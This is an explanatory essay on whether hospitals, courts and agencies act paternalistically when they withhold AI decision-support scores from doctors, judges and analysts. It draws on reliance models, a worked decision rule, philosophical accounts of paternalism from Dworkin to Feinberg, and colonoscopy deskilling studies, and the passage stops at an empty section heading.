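# Paternalism objections to withholding AI advice from expert decision-makers

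## What does it mean to withhold AI advice from an expert, and why would anyone do it?

Withholding AI advice from an expert means keeping a system's recommendation, prediction or risk score from the person who makes the decision, although the system has produced one or could. A hospital that never bought such a system is therefore not withholding advice. Radiologists use these decision-support systems when they read scans, judges when they estimate whether a defendant will return for trial, and child-protection workers when they decide which reports to investigate. Most of the systems show their output on every case, but some designers hold it back on some or all cases because experts sometimes follow bad advice and would have decided better without it.

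A hospital might use a tool that scores chest X-rays for pneumonia from 0 to 100, where a score above 50 suggests the disease. The doctor looks at the X-ray and the patient's notes and enters a provisional diagnosis. The tool then shows its score, unless a second program predicts that this doctor would wrongly follow it. An experienced doctor in good standing finds out about the second program and asks the hospital to show her every score. Whether the hospital should agree depends partly on error rates and partly on how it should treat a competent professional who wants to see the advice.

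### Reliance, good and bad

AI advice is any output that a person may take or leave. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) describes the usual research set-up, which psychologists call a judge-advisor system, where the human is the judge and makes the decision with the AI's help. A score of 80 on the doctor's screen is advice because the doctor still decides what to do, unlike when a program orders antibiotics by itself.

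Overreliance is following AI advice when it is wrong and one's own judgement would have been better. The standard example, which appears in *Show me the evidence* (2026), is a doctor who accepts a mistaken AI diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Underreliance is rejecting AI advice when it is right and one's own judgement is wrong. For example, an X-ray shows pneumonia and the AI gives it a score of 80, but the doctor sticks with her mistaken view that the lungs are clear.

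Many researchers count any acceptance of wrong AI advice as overreliance. That definition is too broad for a dispute about withholding advice, because a doctor who would have made the same mistake alone was not made worse off by seeing the advice. The measure in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) avoids this problem by starting from the decision a person makes before seeing any advice. It excludes cases where that decision already matches the advice, since nobody can tell in those cases whether the person relied on the AI or on their own judgment.

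Automation bias is the tendency to let an automated cue replace one's own search for and weighing of evidence. Human-factors researchers first described it in aviation. *Michael is better than Mehmet* reproduces the classic definition by Mosier and colleagues, which separates two kinds of error. In a commission error, a doctor follows a tool's high pneumonia score even though the X-ray is clear. In an omission error, she misses a broken rib because the tool did not flag one and she stopped looking. Automation bias is a habit of attention that can lead to overreliance, but overreliance can also have other causes, such as a wish to shift responsibility onto the machine.

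### Five ways to withhold

The mildest form of withholding only delays the advice until the expert has committed to a view. For example, radiologists who use ClearRead Xray, a commercial product for chest X-rays, get its advice after they have made a first reading, according to *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024).

A slightly stricter design puts the score behind a button. In *Towards Optimizing Human-Centric Objectives in AI-Assisted Decision-Making With Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2024) describe a system that can choose among four displays: no assistance, an explanation without a recommendation, a recommendation with its explanation, and advice on request. They expected the button to make people think harder about the task. A doctor could press the button every time, so either a delay or a button would settle the dispute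 at the hospital by letting her see every score eventually.

Under announced abstention, the system shows its output on some cases, withholds it on the rest and tells the expert when it does so. Engineers often call this design selective prediction. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) built a version for hospital patients with acute respiratory failure. It gave separate scores from 0 to 100 for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. When the tool abstained on a condition, the clinician saw "the model defers to you" instead of a score. Before starting, clinicians had to tick a box confirming that a missing score might have pointed toward or away from the diagnosis.

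Unannounced hiding also removes the message that advice was withheld. The doctor cannot tell a withheld score from one that never existed, so the doctor at the hospital can object only because she learned about the hiding. In the experiment behind the learned advising policy in *Learning When to Advise Human Decision Makers* (Noti and Chen, 2022), people who got no advice went on to the next case. Hiding the advice and hiding the fact of hiding are separate choices. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (Bondi, Koster and colleagues, 2021) crosses them to get four possible messages, one of which reports that the system has deferred but still shows its prediction. For the same reason, *The Differential Effects of AI Abstention on Advice Acceptance* (Wolczynski, Liel and colleagues, 2026) treats abstention as both the rule for when the system gives no advice and what users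 learn about that rule.

In the last form, the doctor has no access to the tool's advice. The tool still runs, perhaps to sort the queue of films or for research, but she never sees a score. This form removes the most advice, but it is not obviously the worst to work under. A doctor who knows she has no access at least knows that she is working without advice, which she can't tell if her screen leaves things out without notice.

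### Doubt about the advice and doubt about the person

Usually, the human is expected to catch the AI's mistakes. Article 14 of the EU AI Act, for example, calls for high-risk systems to be designed so that the people overseeing them can stay alert to automation bias and override the output, according to *Beyond Automation*. Withholding advice shifts part of that job to software. In *Auditor models to suppress poor artificial intelligence predictions*, Brown, Wrenn and colleagues (2026) want to spare clinicians the work of telling harmless predictions from harmful ones. Another motive is to save time, because experts need effort to reconcile their own view with advice that contradicts it.

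A system can withhold advice because the advice itself is in doubt. In Brown and colleagues' design, a second model, the auditor, learns from the first model's record which predictions are likely to be wrong or highly uncertain, and the system hides them. Bondi and colleagues use a simpler rule, under which a human decides every case in one band of scores where the AI is less likely than a person to be right. The designers set the edges of the band to maximize the combined accuracy of human and machine, with a cap on the share of cases that people must handle. If the hospital adopted such a rule, it might hide all scores between 40 and 60 from every doctor, and it could easily give them the explanation it owed them, that the tool is unreliable in that range.

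A hospital may also withhold advice because of doubt about the person. It may hide a score that is good by the tool's usual standard from one doctor, while showing it to her colleague in the next room, because a statistical model, called a reliance model, predicts that she in particular will misuse it. The message "the model defers to you" would then be misleading, since the score was hidden because of a prediction about her behaviour. Many designs combine doubt about the AI with doubt about the person. The policy of Buçinca and colleagues uses whether the AI is likely to be right, how the person has done on similar questions, and their answers to a short questionnaire on how much they like effortful thinking.

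### How a reliance model decides

Wolczynski and colleagues give a full recipe in their 2024 framework. Transferred to the hospital, it runs as follows.

1. The doctor works through old cases with known answers, where no patient can come to harm. For each case the developers record her first diagnosis, her confidence in it, the tool's advice, the tool's confidence and, where the two disagree, whether she switches.
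2. From these records they fit a model that estimates *p*, the probability that she will accept advice that contradicts her, given her confidence and the tool's.
3. They train another model to estimate how likely it is that a given patient has the disease.
4. They attach a loss to each false negative (an untreated pneumonia), a loss to each false positive (antibiotics for healthy lungs), and a smaller loss, *α*, to the effort of reconciling one piece of contradictory advice.
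5. They test the system before any live use. On a live case the doctor enters her diagnosis first. If the tool agrees with her, the advice cannot change the decision. If it disagrees, the software compares the expected loss with the score on the screen and the expected loss without it, and shows the score only if that lowers the loss.

Write *D* for the expected loss if the doctor's diagnosis stands and *T* for the expected loss if the tool's advice prevails. Hiding the score costs *D*. Showing it costs *p* × *T* + (1 − *p*) × *D* + *α*. The score therefore appears when

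*p* × (*D* − *T*) > *α*.

Suppose the doctor sees no pneumonia, the tool predicts pneumonia, and the chance of pneumonia under the disease model is 70%. Suppose also that a missed pneumonia counts as a loss of 2 and needless antibiotics as a loss of 1. Then *D* is 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, *T* is 0.3 × 1 = 0.3, and the difference is 1.1. With *α* at 0.2, the system shows the score to a doctor who accepts such advice half the time, because 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 is more than 0.2, but withholds it from one who accepts it one time in ten, because 0.1 × 1.1 = 0.11 is less.

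So under this formula, good advice is withheld from a doctor who would probably ignore it. That is a valid reason to withhold advice, but the hospital is worried about a doctor who would follow bad advice. *p* does little to address that worry, because it only scales the gap between *D* and *T*. If reconciling advice took no time or effort, *p* would drop out and the rule would only compare the tool's likely answer with the doctor's.

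To capture the hospital's worry, the developers have to split *p* in two. Let *r* be the chance that the doctor switches when a contradicting score is right, *w* the chance that she switches when it is wrong, and *q* the chance that the score is right. The software can only provide *q*. If it could identify wrong scores with certainty, the developers would correct them instead of hiding them. If we set *α* aside and count both kinds of error equally, showing the score repairs a mistake with probability *q* × *r* and causes one with probability (1 − *q*) × *w*, so the software should show it when *q* × *r* is larger.

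If a score has a 60% chance of being right, a doctor who follows 80% of right scores and 30% of wrong ones gains from seeing it, with a 0.48 chance of following a right score against 0.12 for a wrong one. A doctor who follows half of the right scores and 80% of the wrong ones loses slightly, 0.30 against 0.32, so the software hides the score from her even though it is more likely right than wrong. If she follows right and wrong scores at the same rate (*r* = *w*), the rule depends only on whether *q*, the chance that the score is right, is above one half, and the doubt is only about the advice. Doubting the doctor therefore means claiming that she can't tell the tool's good scores from its bad ones, or that she follows the bad ones more often. The second could happen to a capable doctor, for instance if the films that mislead the tool also shake her confidence.

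Researchers can measure both rates in the practice phase. *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) defines over-reliance as the share of wrong AI predictions that people switch to (*w*), and under-reliance as the share of right ones that they refuse (1 − *r*). *Learning to Make Adherence-Aware Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses a cruder measure, the probability that a person follows the AI's advice, and builds it into a system that can withhold advice over a sequence of decisions.

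Researchers disagree about how long such measurements stay accurate. *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (2023) treats a person's rate of overreliance as an individual trait that a system could learn once and then use. Srinivasan and Thomason object to treating reliance as stable, because each piece of good or bad advice changes how much the user trusts the next one. On their view, a model fitted to the doctor in March may describe her poorly in June, so the hospital would have to keep measuring her.

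### The objection and the defence

The doctor objects that nobody else has the right to decide what she may know. She holds the licence, signs the diagnosis and answers for it if it is wrong. Every day she sees old films, laboratory values and colleagues' hunches, some of them unreliable, and nobody screens those for her. She wants to see the AI's score and judge it for herself. The 2026 paper by Wolczynski and colleagues anticipates this preference in some users.

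The hospital's simplest answer is that withholding scores is better for the patient. If the reliance model is right about the doctor, then over many patients, more will get the wrong treatment if she sees every score than if she works without them. Patients are the ones harmed by those errors, and their interest is in a correct diagnosis, not in what she gets to read. This answer depends on a forecast about her that may be mistaken. It also appeals to the patients' good rather than the doctor's, whereas paternalism is usually defined as interfering with people for their own good.

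## Is it paternalism when the person protected is a patient or a defendant?

The hospital says that it hides scores for the sake of patients, and that may be enough to show that paternalism is the wrong word. Gerald Dworkin, an American philosopher, gives the usual analysis in *Paternalism*, his entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, and Begon's survey *Recent Work on Paternalism* takes his definition as the standard one. On Dworkin's analysis, X acts paternalistically toward Y by doing or omitting something when:

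1. the act or omission interferes with Y's liberty or autonomy,
2. X does it without Y's consent, and
3. X does it only because X believes it will make Y better off, or otherwise serve Y's interests, values or good.

### Does the doctor have a right to the score?

Hiding a score leaves the doctor free to enter any diagnosis she likes, so it interferes with her less obviously than a locked door would. Dworkin still lists withholding information as a clear case of interference, alongside lying and threats of force, but only when the person has a right to the information. He contrasts these cases with a father who doubts one child's financial sense and leaves that child's share to a sibling, with instructions to spend it in the first child's interest. The first child had no legal claim to the money, and Dworkin sees no interference with the child's liberty or, on most views, autonomy.

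The hospital can say that the score is like the father's money, because it pays for the tool and could cancel the contract tomorrow, and the doctor would have no complaint if it had never bought one. She can answer that she signs the diagnosis. If a court can hold her liable for missing a pneumonia that the hospital's computer had flagged, her responsibility gives her a claim to see the flag, whoever owns the software. The hospital could weaken this claim by taking on the liability for every case in which it hid a score. She can also claim the score on her patient's behalf, just as a laboratory may not withhold a patient's blood result because the doctor who ordered it tends to misread such results.

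Laboratories do hold back results that fail quality control, though, and a hospital does much the same when it hides all scores between 40 and 60 because the tool is unreliable in that range. The comparison fails for a reliance model, which hides a score from one doctor and shows an equally good one to her colleague. So the doctor's claim is fairly strong when the hospital withholds a score because it doubts her judgment, but weak when it doubts the score's reliability.

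Dworkin concedes that paternalism is no longer a purely descriptive concept if people must first settle who has a right to what. Ben-Moshe (2023), in *Internal and External Paternalism*, avoids this problem with a broader condition that covers any interference with a person's decision-making, including interference with freedom of information. Under this condition, a hospital that withholds the score interferes with the doctor whether or not she has a right to it. Delaying the score or putting it behind a button would hardly count, since she can still see every score in the end.

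### Does accepting the job count as consent?

Dworkin's condition is that the person has not consented, which is easier to meet than a condition that they refused. He points out that people who don't know what someone is doing to them neither consent nor refuse. Hiding AI advice from a doctor without telling them therefore meets the condition, even if the doctor never complains.

If a hospital announces that it withholds AI advice, it can argue that a doctor consented by taking the job. Nicolas Cornell's *A Third Theory of Paternalism* (2015) discusses a dinner party that bears on this argument. The economist Richard Thaler once took a bowl of cashews away from his guests so that they would still be hungry for dinner, and nobody minded. Cornell suggests that one plausible explanation is that guests give their host some control over the evening. They don't give the host control over their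 weight, so a host who takes back the dessert because the guests are getting fat has gone too far.

A doctor likewise gives the hospital control over which tools it buys and who may log in to them. It is much less clear that she gives it control over how much to trust a piece of evidence in a case she signs for. A clause in her contract about following hospital policy on clinical software does little to show that she agreed to a program that predicts her mistakes. The hospital would have a stronger claim that she agreed if it had explained the program when it hired her.

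Even then, accepting an employer's authority doesn't mean agreeing to each use of it, and this doctor has asked to see every score. Dworkin's looser definition requires only that the person "would prefer not to be treated this way". On that wording, her request is enough to show that the hospital lacks the consent that would clear it of paternalism.

### Whose good does the hospital seek?

The charge of paternalism seems to fail on the condition that the interference be for the person's own good. If the reliance model works, the patient gets the right treatment. Suppose, similarly, that a court office hides a tool's estimate of flight risk from a judge because she gives high scores too much weight. This helps defendants who would otherwise have waited for trial in jail. If she gives low scores too much weight instead, hiding the estimate helps the public. The judge gains little in either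 case. By Dworkin's definition, then, neither the hospital nor the court office is acting paternalistically toward the expert.

The hospital's motives may be mixed, however, since hiding a misleading score also spares the doctor a lawsuit and an embarrassing error. Dworkin's condition says "only because", so any second motive is enough to clear the hospital of paternalism, and he asks whether that makes the condition too strong. Cornell adds that groups rarely have one motive. In his example, some legislators vote for a motorcycle helmet law to protect riders, some to save on health care and some to please a helmet manufacturer. Similarly, a hospital committee's safety officer may want to protect patients while its lawyer wants to avoid legal claims.

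One way to identify the motive for hiding advice is to leave out one of the parties and see whether the reason for hiding it remains. By this test, the decision rule from the previous section does not always act for the patient's sake. In the worked example, it hid a score from a doctor who seldom accepts contradicting advice, because the effort of reconciling the score with her own view outweighed the patient's small expected gain. Hiding the score leaves the patient slightly worse off. If the effort counts because it tires the doctor, the hospital has overridden her for her own comfort, which is paternalism in Dworkin's ordinary sense. If it counts because it takes up paid time, the hospital is saving money.

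### Harm to others

John Stuart Mill's harm principle, from *On Liberty* (1859), explains why withholding AI advice is easier to defend when it is done to protect patients. Mill held that society may use its power over people against their will only to prevent harm to others, and that their own good is not a sufficient reason. Groll (2018), in *Paternalism and Rights*, quotes Mill's related claim that over "his own body and mind, the individual is sovereign". A doctor's sovereignty over herself does not extend to a patient's X-ray. Mill also wrote that nobody should be punished simply for being drunk, but that a soldier or a policeman should be punished for being drunk on duty. A doctor on shift is like the policeman, because other people depend on her judgement.

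In an earlier essay, also called *Paternalism*, Dworkin finds two kinds of argument in Mill against interfering with people for their own good. One appeals to utility and can establish only a presumption against it, while the other appeals to the absolute value of free choice. Neither gives much reason to protect a choice whose harms fall on someone else.

Mill's harm principle answers the charge of paternalism when a hospital hides AI scores from clinicians to protect patients, but it does not by itself justify hiding them. Mill held that only harm to others can justify interference, and he warned that it does not always do so. The hospital still has to show that the harm is real and that hiding the scores prevents it.

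Withholding AI advice from an expert can also be called paternalistic toward the patient. Dworkin separates pure paternalism, in which the state restricts only the people it protects, from impure paternalism, in which it restricts others as well. A rule against swimming without a lifeguard is pure, while a ban on making cigarettes is impure because it restricts manufacturers, who may not smoke, in order to protect smokers. Dworkin considers the cigarette ban paternalistic, even though it restricts manufacturers, because smokers who know the risks consent to the harm. A ban on air pollution is not paternalistic, because the people who breathe the polluted air never agreed to it.

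Most patients have never heard of the pneumonia tool, so they have agreed neither to a doctor who sees its scores nor to one who doesn't. A hospital that withholds the scores to protect them is like a state that limits factory smoke to protect people who never agreed to breathe it. But suppose a patient knows about the tool, tells the hospital that he wants his doctor to see its score, and accepts the risk that it will mislead her. If the hospital hides the score anyway because he will be better off, it overrides his informed choice for his own good. The hospital is then acting paternalistically toward the patient, not the doctor, much as a state that bans the manufacture of cigarettes is acting paternalistically toward smokers.

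Defendants seldom choose what information a court uses, but a defence lawyer with a favourable risk score might ask the judge to look at it. If the court office refuses because this defendant will do better without the score, that is also impure paternalism. If it refuses because defendants as a group do better when judges see no scores, it is protecting other defendants at this one's expense, which is not paternalism.

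### Accounts on which the charge survives

Some philosophers think Dworkin's definition misses what people resent. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin drops the requirement that the act be for the person's own good. Her definition, which Groll reproduces in full, has four parts. A acts paternalistically toward B when A's conduct:

- aims to affect B, or the area in which B may legitimately act, or aims to avoid such an effect,
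- puts A's judgement or agency in the place of B's,
- concerns B's own interests or other matters that are legitimately under B's control, and
- rests on A's view that A's judgement or agency is, or probably is, better than B's in some respect.

Shiffrin's account covers the doctor because it includes the words "or other matters." In her example, someone takes over another person's question in an academic discussion so that it is put properly, and the questioner need not benefit.

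The reliance model easily fits most of the definition. The hospital wants to change what the doctor decides, and it uses software to decide whether a score deserves attention because it trusts the software more than her on that point. The remaining question is whether weighing evidence about her patient is legitimately under her control. If it is, the hospital acts paternalistically even though every benefit goes to the patient.

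It is less clear whether hiding scores between 40 and 60 from everyone is paternalistic. The hospital is not replacing anyone's judgement if those scores carry no information. But if they carry some, the hospital must be assuming that its doctors can't discount them properly, and every doctor can then make the paternalism objection.

Shiffrin also thinks that A can act paternalistically without violating any separate right of B's. On her view, the hospital's ownership of the software is therefore no defence against the charge of paternalism. Groll finds her claim about rights puzzling. He thinks it natural to say that B has a claim against A's taking over a matter that is legitimately B's to control.

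Cornell agrees with Shiffrin that paternalism is a kind of insult, but he thinks the insult lies in what the act expresses, not in its motive. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Judith Thomson, Alfred wants his dying wife dead and buys her what he believes is poison, but it is the only cure for her illness. He may give it to her, and his motive makes him a bad husband without making the act wrong. Cornell also argues that paternalism is supposed to be a reason against a policy while people are still deciding on it, so whether a policy is paternalistic can't depend on why they end up voting for it. People can also be paternalistic by accident. A park ranger who bans climbing on some rocks only to protect the lichen may still give climbers fair grounds to complain.

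On Cornell's account, an act is paternalistic when it gives another person some benefit, though perhaps not a net one, and implies that the actor knows better than she does what will benefit her. Taken strictly, this covers the reliance model only if hiding a score benefits the doctor, for example by sparing her a mistake. In a footnote, Cornell offers a variant modelled on Shiffrin, in which A interferes with B's control of a matter and implies that A knows better about it. This variant applies to hiding the score from the doctor, whoever benefits.

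How insulting the act is depends on context and on what justification is available. In Cornell's example of daylight saving time, the government changes everyone's habits for their benefit, but it can explain that nobody could shift the working day alone, which casts no doubt on anyone's judgement. A hospital can give the same kind of explanation for hiding an unreliable band of scores from all its staff, but not for hiding good scores from one doctor. Cornell also thinks a friend who interferes with someone's smoking is less insulting if the friend smokes too. By the same reasoning, the doctor might mind less if the head of department worked under the same program.

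Secretly withholding AI advice is awkward for this account, since it is hard to see what an act expresses to an expert who never notices it. Cornell could say that the act still implies a low opinion of her, as a remark made behind her back does. But the secrecy seems to be a separate wrong that insult does not obviously explain.

Another doubt is that the low opinion of the expert's reasoning may be correct. Begon reports the argument that distrusting someone's reasoning need not be insulting, because everybody reasons badly some of the time. She also describes the reply that a person's autonomy is a reason not to act on such distrust even when it is justified. That reply works best for choices about one's own life, and is hard to defend to a patient who will get the wrong drug.

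Groll holds that paternalism wrongs competent adults by violating their right to be the only ones who act solely, or overridingly, for their own good, unless they authorise someone else. In his example, Fatima is losing her hearing and wants to use her friend Rob's car to get to a loud concert. Rob hides his own keys to protect her. He takes nothing that belongs to her, but Groll thinks he still wrongs her because he acts for her good without caring whether she wants his help.

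Like Rob, the hospital is withholding its own property. On Groll's view, it violates the doctor's right if it hides the score for her own good without her authorisation, but not if it hides the score for the patient's sake. Groll thinks the violation counts against the act, though other reasons can sometimes outweigh it.

### Hiding scores to preserve the doctor's skills

One kind of withholding fits even Dworkin's definition. Suppose the hospital hides all scores from the doctor on Fridays so that she does not forget how to read films unaided, though she would rather see them. If the hospital did this only for its own patients, the ordinary defence would apply. But if she is leaving next year for a clinic that has no such tool, and the hospital wants her to be ready for it, then the hospital is interfering with her, against her wishes, for her own good.

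Many doctors share the hospital's worry. *Is AI ruining our skills?* (Lenharo, 2026) reports a survey of US health-care workers in which 77% of physicians and 70% of nurses feared losing skills through over-reliance on AI. A doctor who signs up for AI-free Fridays for that reason has consented, so holding her to the arrangement is not paternalistic while she still wants it.

Most of this debate rests on evidence from colonoscopy, in which a doctor looks through the bowel with a camera. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that installed AI in late 2021 to mark suspected polyps on the screen. For a randomised trial, the system switched on or off according to the date. The researchers compared only examinations done without AI, from roughly three months before the installation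 and three months after it. The 19 endoscopists had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

Before the AI was installed, doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 226 of 795 unaided examinations (28.4%). Afterwards, they found at least one in 145 of 648 unaided examinations (22.4%). The 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points, and the drop remained after adjustment for patients' age and sex. The rate fell at all four centres.

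The study can't show that AI caused the drop. The number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382 between the two periods, and Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London suggested that the extra workload might be responsible (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025). Budzyń and colleagues explain that Poland had suspended its screening programme, which freed capacity for other patients, and they list this as a possible confounder. Detection rates also fell most at the centres where they had started highest, as one would expect if those rates had been high partly by luck.

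The journal printed several replies. In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) proposed the term "skill reallocation". When a tool reliably spots polyps, doctors practise spotting them less and turn their attention to other tasks, such as exposing more of the bowel wall. Van de Sande and colleagues consider this harmless as long as hospitals preserve the abilities doctors need when the tool fails, and they recommend scheduled practice with the AI off. Levartovsky and Kopylov wanted AI-off sessions for trainees in particular. In their reply, the Polish researchers called their work hypothesis-generating and asked for trials.

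A Norwegian trial has since found no lasting loss of skill. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after the researchers took it away. The six experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm in 28.3% of examinations before AI, 26.7% with it and 27.2% afterwards. The seven inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% afterwards, which was not significantly different from their starting rate once the researchers adjusted for differences between patients. Some of the inexperienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase, so the trial could have missed a modest effect.

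The two results may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss of skill may fade after doctors stop using the tool. Two reviews from autumn 2026 do not settle the question. *Augmentation or erosion?* found direct evidence of lost skill in only one study, the Polish one, and *Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer* calls the research inconsistent.

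These two studies are a weak basis for AI-free Fridays because neither tested withholding AI as a remedy. In the Polish centres, doctors did 648 of their 1,382 later examinations without AI, and their unaided detection rate still fell. If AI caused the fall, doing nearly half of the examinations without AI did not prevent it.

Withholding AI advice may also harm patients. In the same months, the Polish doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of examinations with AI and 22.4% without it. If that gap is real, the harm principle supports the doctor who wants to see the advice. The gap may be small or absent for other tools, and the experienced Norwegian doctors did no better with AI than without it.

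The hospital may also be wrong about which skills are worth keeping, and could make a doctor spend her Fridays practising an obsolete one. In Tanner's report *Will AI make doctors better—or make them less skilled?* (2026), the surgeon Nabil Chehade remembers worrying that colleagues who trained on keyhole surgery would not know how to open an abdomen when something went wrong. He says that fifteen or twenty years later, they don't need to.

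### Who has authority over the expert?

On Shiffrin's and Groll's accounts, whether withholding advice is paternalistic depends largely on what the expert has authorised and what is hers to decide, and these differ between a hospital ward, a government office and a courtroom.

Hospitals have the most authority over doctors in training. Groll doesn't think a professor is being paternalistic when he makes students hand in drafts they would rather not write, because students authorise him to run the course partly with their good in mind. A radiology resident is in a similar position, and a teaching hospital that hides AI scores from her until she can read a film alone is doing its job. Dyrda (2026) reports in *The AI blind spot reckoning in academic medicine* that Banner Health, an American hospital system, already scrutinises every AI tool before it reaches trainees.

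The hospital has less authority over a doctor once she qualifies. It can still choose its equipment and set safety rules, but she holds her own licence and answers for her own diagnoses. A department-wide rule looks like an ordinary use of the hospital's powers, but a program that assesses her case by case looks more like supervision, which she may never have agreed to.

An agency has more control over its analysts than a hospital has over its doctors. An intelligence report or a child-protection assessment normally goes out in the agency's name, and the agency decides what the analyst may see. Intelligence analysts in particular work under need-to-know rules and expect not to see some information that their colleagues have. So an agency that hides a risk score from an analyst takes less from her than a hospital takes from a doctor by doing the same, because she was entitled to less in the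 first place.

Withholding AI advice may also have reasons that have nothing to do with the expert's own good. *The Silent Cost of Artificial Intelligence Assistance* (2026) argues that military and aerospace operators should regularly work without algorithmic support, because an enemy or a failure may take it away, and that commanders should treat unaided performance as a measure of readiness. An operator may dislike working this way, but the purpose is to keep the unit working if the support is lost.

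Nobody supervises an independent judge in this way. Legislatures can pass laws about what evidence courts may consider, and appeal courts can reverse a ruling, but they do so through public rules and published reasons. A court office that uses a reliance model of a particular judge to decide, for each defendant, whether to show her the score is deciding part of the case. On Shiffrin's account this is a serious objection, because weighing what bears on a defendant's liberty is the judge's task. The objection has little to do with the judge's own good, so Dworkin's definition does not cover it. People who object on behalf of the judge might do better to appeal to judicial independence.

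The table sets out how the four accounts classify the main cases, assuming in each that the expert has not agreed to the hiding.

| Case | Dworkin | Shiffrin | Cornell | Groll |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospital hides good scores from one doctor to protect patients | No | Yes, if weighing scores is up to her | Yes on his variant about control | No |
| Hospital hides an unreliable band of scores from all doctors and tells them | No | Usually not | Little or no insult | No |
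| Hospital hides a score that an informed patient wants his doctor to see, for his own good | Yes, toward the patient | Yes, toward the patient | Yes, toward the patient | Yes, toward the patient |
| Hospital hides scores solely to preserve a doctor's skills | Yes, if she has a right to them | Yes | Yes | Yes, unless her role authorises it |
| Court office hides risk scores from one judge to protect defendants | No | Yes | Yes on his variant about control | No |

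## Can overreliance justify soft paternalism toward a competent expert?

A hospital that hides good scores from one doctor may have to accept that it treats her paternalistically, at least on Shiffrin's account. It can still argue that this is soft paternalism, which hardly anyone opposes. On this argument, a doctor who gives up a correct diagnosis for a wrong score is not really choosing, so hiding the score overrides no real choice.

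### Mill's bridge

The usual test for this argument comes from *On Liberty*, where Mill imagines someone about to cross an unsafe bridge. If there is no time to warn him, a bystander may seize him and turn him back "without any real infringement of his liberty", because he does not want to fall into the river. If the bridge is only risky, Mill thinks the bystander should warn the walker and leave the decision to him, because only the walker can judge whether his reason for crossing is worth the risk. Mill makes an exception for a walker who is a child, delirious or too agitated to think.

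In Dworkin's version, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the walker speaks only Japanese and nobody can make him understand that the bridge is damaged. A soft paternalist would hold him back long enough to find out whether he knows about the damage. If he knows and still wants to cross, even if he wants to die, the soft paternalist lets him go. A hard paternalist thinks it is sometimes right to keep holding him.

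The philosopher Joel Feinberg worked out the soft view in the most detail. His critic Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* that Feinberg treats voluntariness as a matter of degree. Coercion, mistakes about relevant facts, emotions that prevent clear thinking, bad reasoning and haste all make a choice less voluntary. Feinberg protects a choice from interference if it is "voluntary enough", and he requires more voluntariness when the chooser risks greater or more permanent harm to herself. On this view, a slightly drunk man may buy a coat, but a parachute school should turn him away.

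### Means and ends

A weak paternalist will interfere only with the means people choose, when those means defeat their own ends. Dworkin's example is a driver who prefers safety to convenience but doesn't wear a seat belt. A strong paternalist will also correct people's ends, and would make a motorcyclist wear a helmet even if he sincerely cares more about feeling the wind in his hair than about his safety.

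Many writers use "strong" and "weak" paternalism as synonyms for "hard" and "soft" paternalism. Pope (2004), for instance, does so in *Counting the Dragon's Teeth and Claws*. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, mentions another usage, in which a ban is hard and a financial incentive is soft.

Suppose the doctor only wants to get diagnoses right. She knows from her own record that seeing the AI's scores makes her less accurate, but she insists on seeing them because she expects to do better next time. If the hospital hides them for her own good, its paternalism is hard because it overrides an informed choice, and weak because it serves her own goal. If she would accept a few more errors to weigh all the evidence herself, hiding the scores is both hard and strong paternalism. If she has never heard of overreliance, hiding them for a week until somebody can explain it to her is soft paternalism.

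### What a warning changes

Unlike Mill's bystander, the hospital has plenty of time to tell the doctor that experts often follow wrong scores, and to show her that she followed 80% of them in the practice cases. If she understands this and still asks for every score, the soft paternalist seems bound to show them to her. Dworkin's version of the bridge example supports a pause while the hospital finds out what she knows, but permanently hiding scores from her goes well beyond that.

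Mill's distinction between certainty and danger also favours the expert. He would let us stop someone from crossing a bridge known to be unsafe if there were no time to warn him, but if the bridge were only dangerous, he would allow only a warning. The software can show only that a score is probably wrong, so by this test it may warn the expert but not withhold the score. But Mill's reason was that only the person crossing can weigh a risk to himself. The risk from a misleading score falls mostly on the patient, so the harm principle applies instead of the bridge test.

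A defender of hiding the scores can reply that the doctor makes two choices. She asks for the scores calmly and with full information. Hours later, tired and unsure of a film, she gives up a correct diagnosis because the screen shows an 80. She chose only to see the scores, not to follow bad ones. On Feinberg's account, bad reasoning makes a choice less voluntary, so the hospital could accept that her request is voluntary and say that it is protecting her from the later, less voluntary choice.

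This reply applies too broadly. If the influence of bad advice is enough to make a choice involuntary, nearly every misdiagnosis is involuntary. Conly objects that Feinberg already counts as involuntary many things that people do quite willingly without thinking very clearly. Human advice can mislead doctors too, yet hospitals don't screen their calls to senior colleagues for that reason. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which physicians received the same wrong advice, attributed to either an AI or a human expert, and lost accuracy to a similar extent.

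The doctor can also take the pull of the scores into account when she asks to see them. Arneson describes young adults who start smoking even though they know that older smokers tend to regret having started. On Feinberg's view, their choice should be respected because the present self may decide for the future one. By the same reasoning, a doctor who knows how strongly wrong scores affect her and still wants to see them has accepted that influence. The case for withholding the scores is stronger if she underestimates their pull. A doctor who believes her training has made her immune may be mistaken about a fact that matters to her decision, and if so, her wish is less than fully voluntary by Feinberg's standard.

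### Whether warning and training remove the pull

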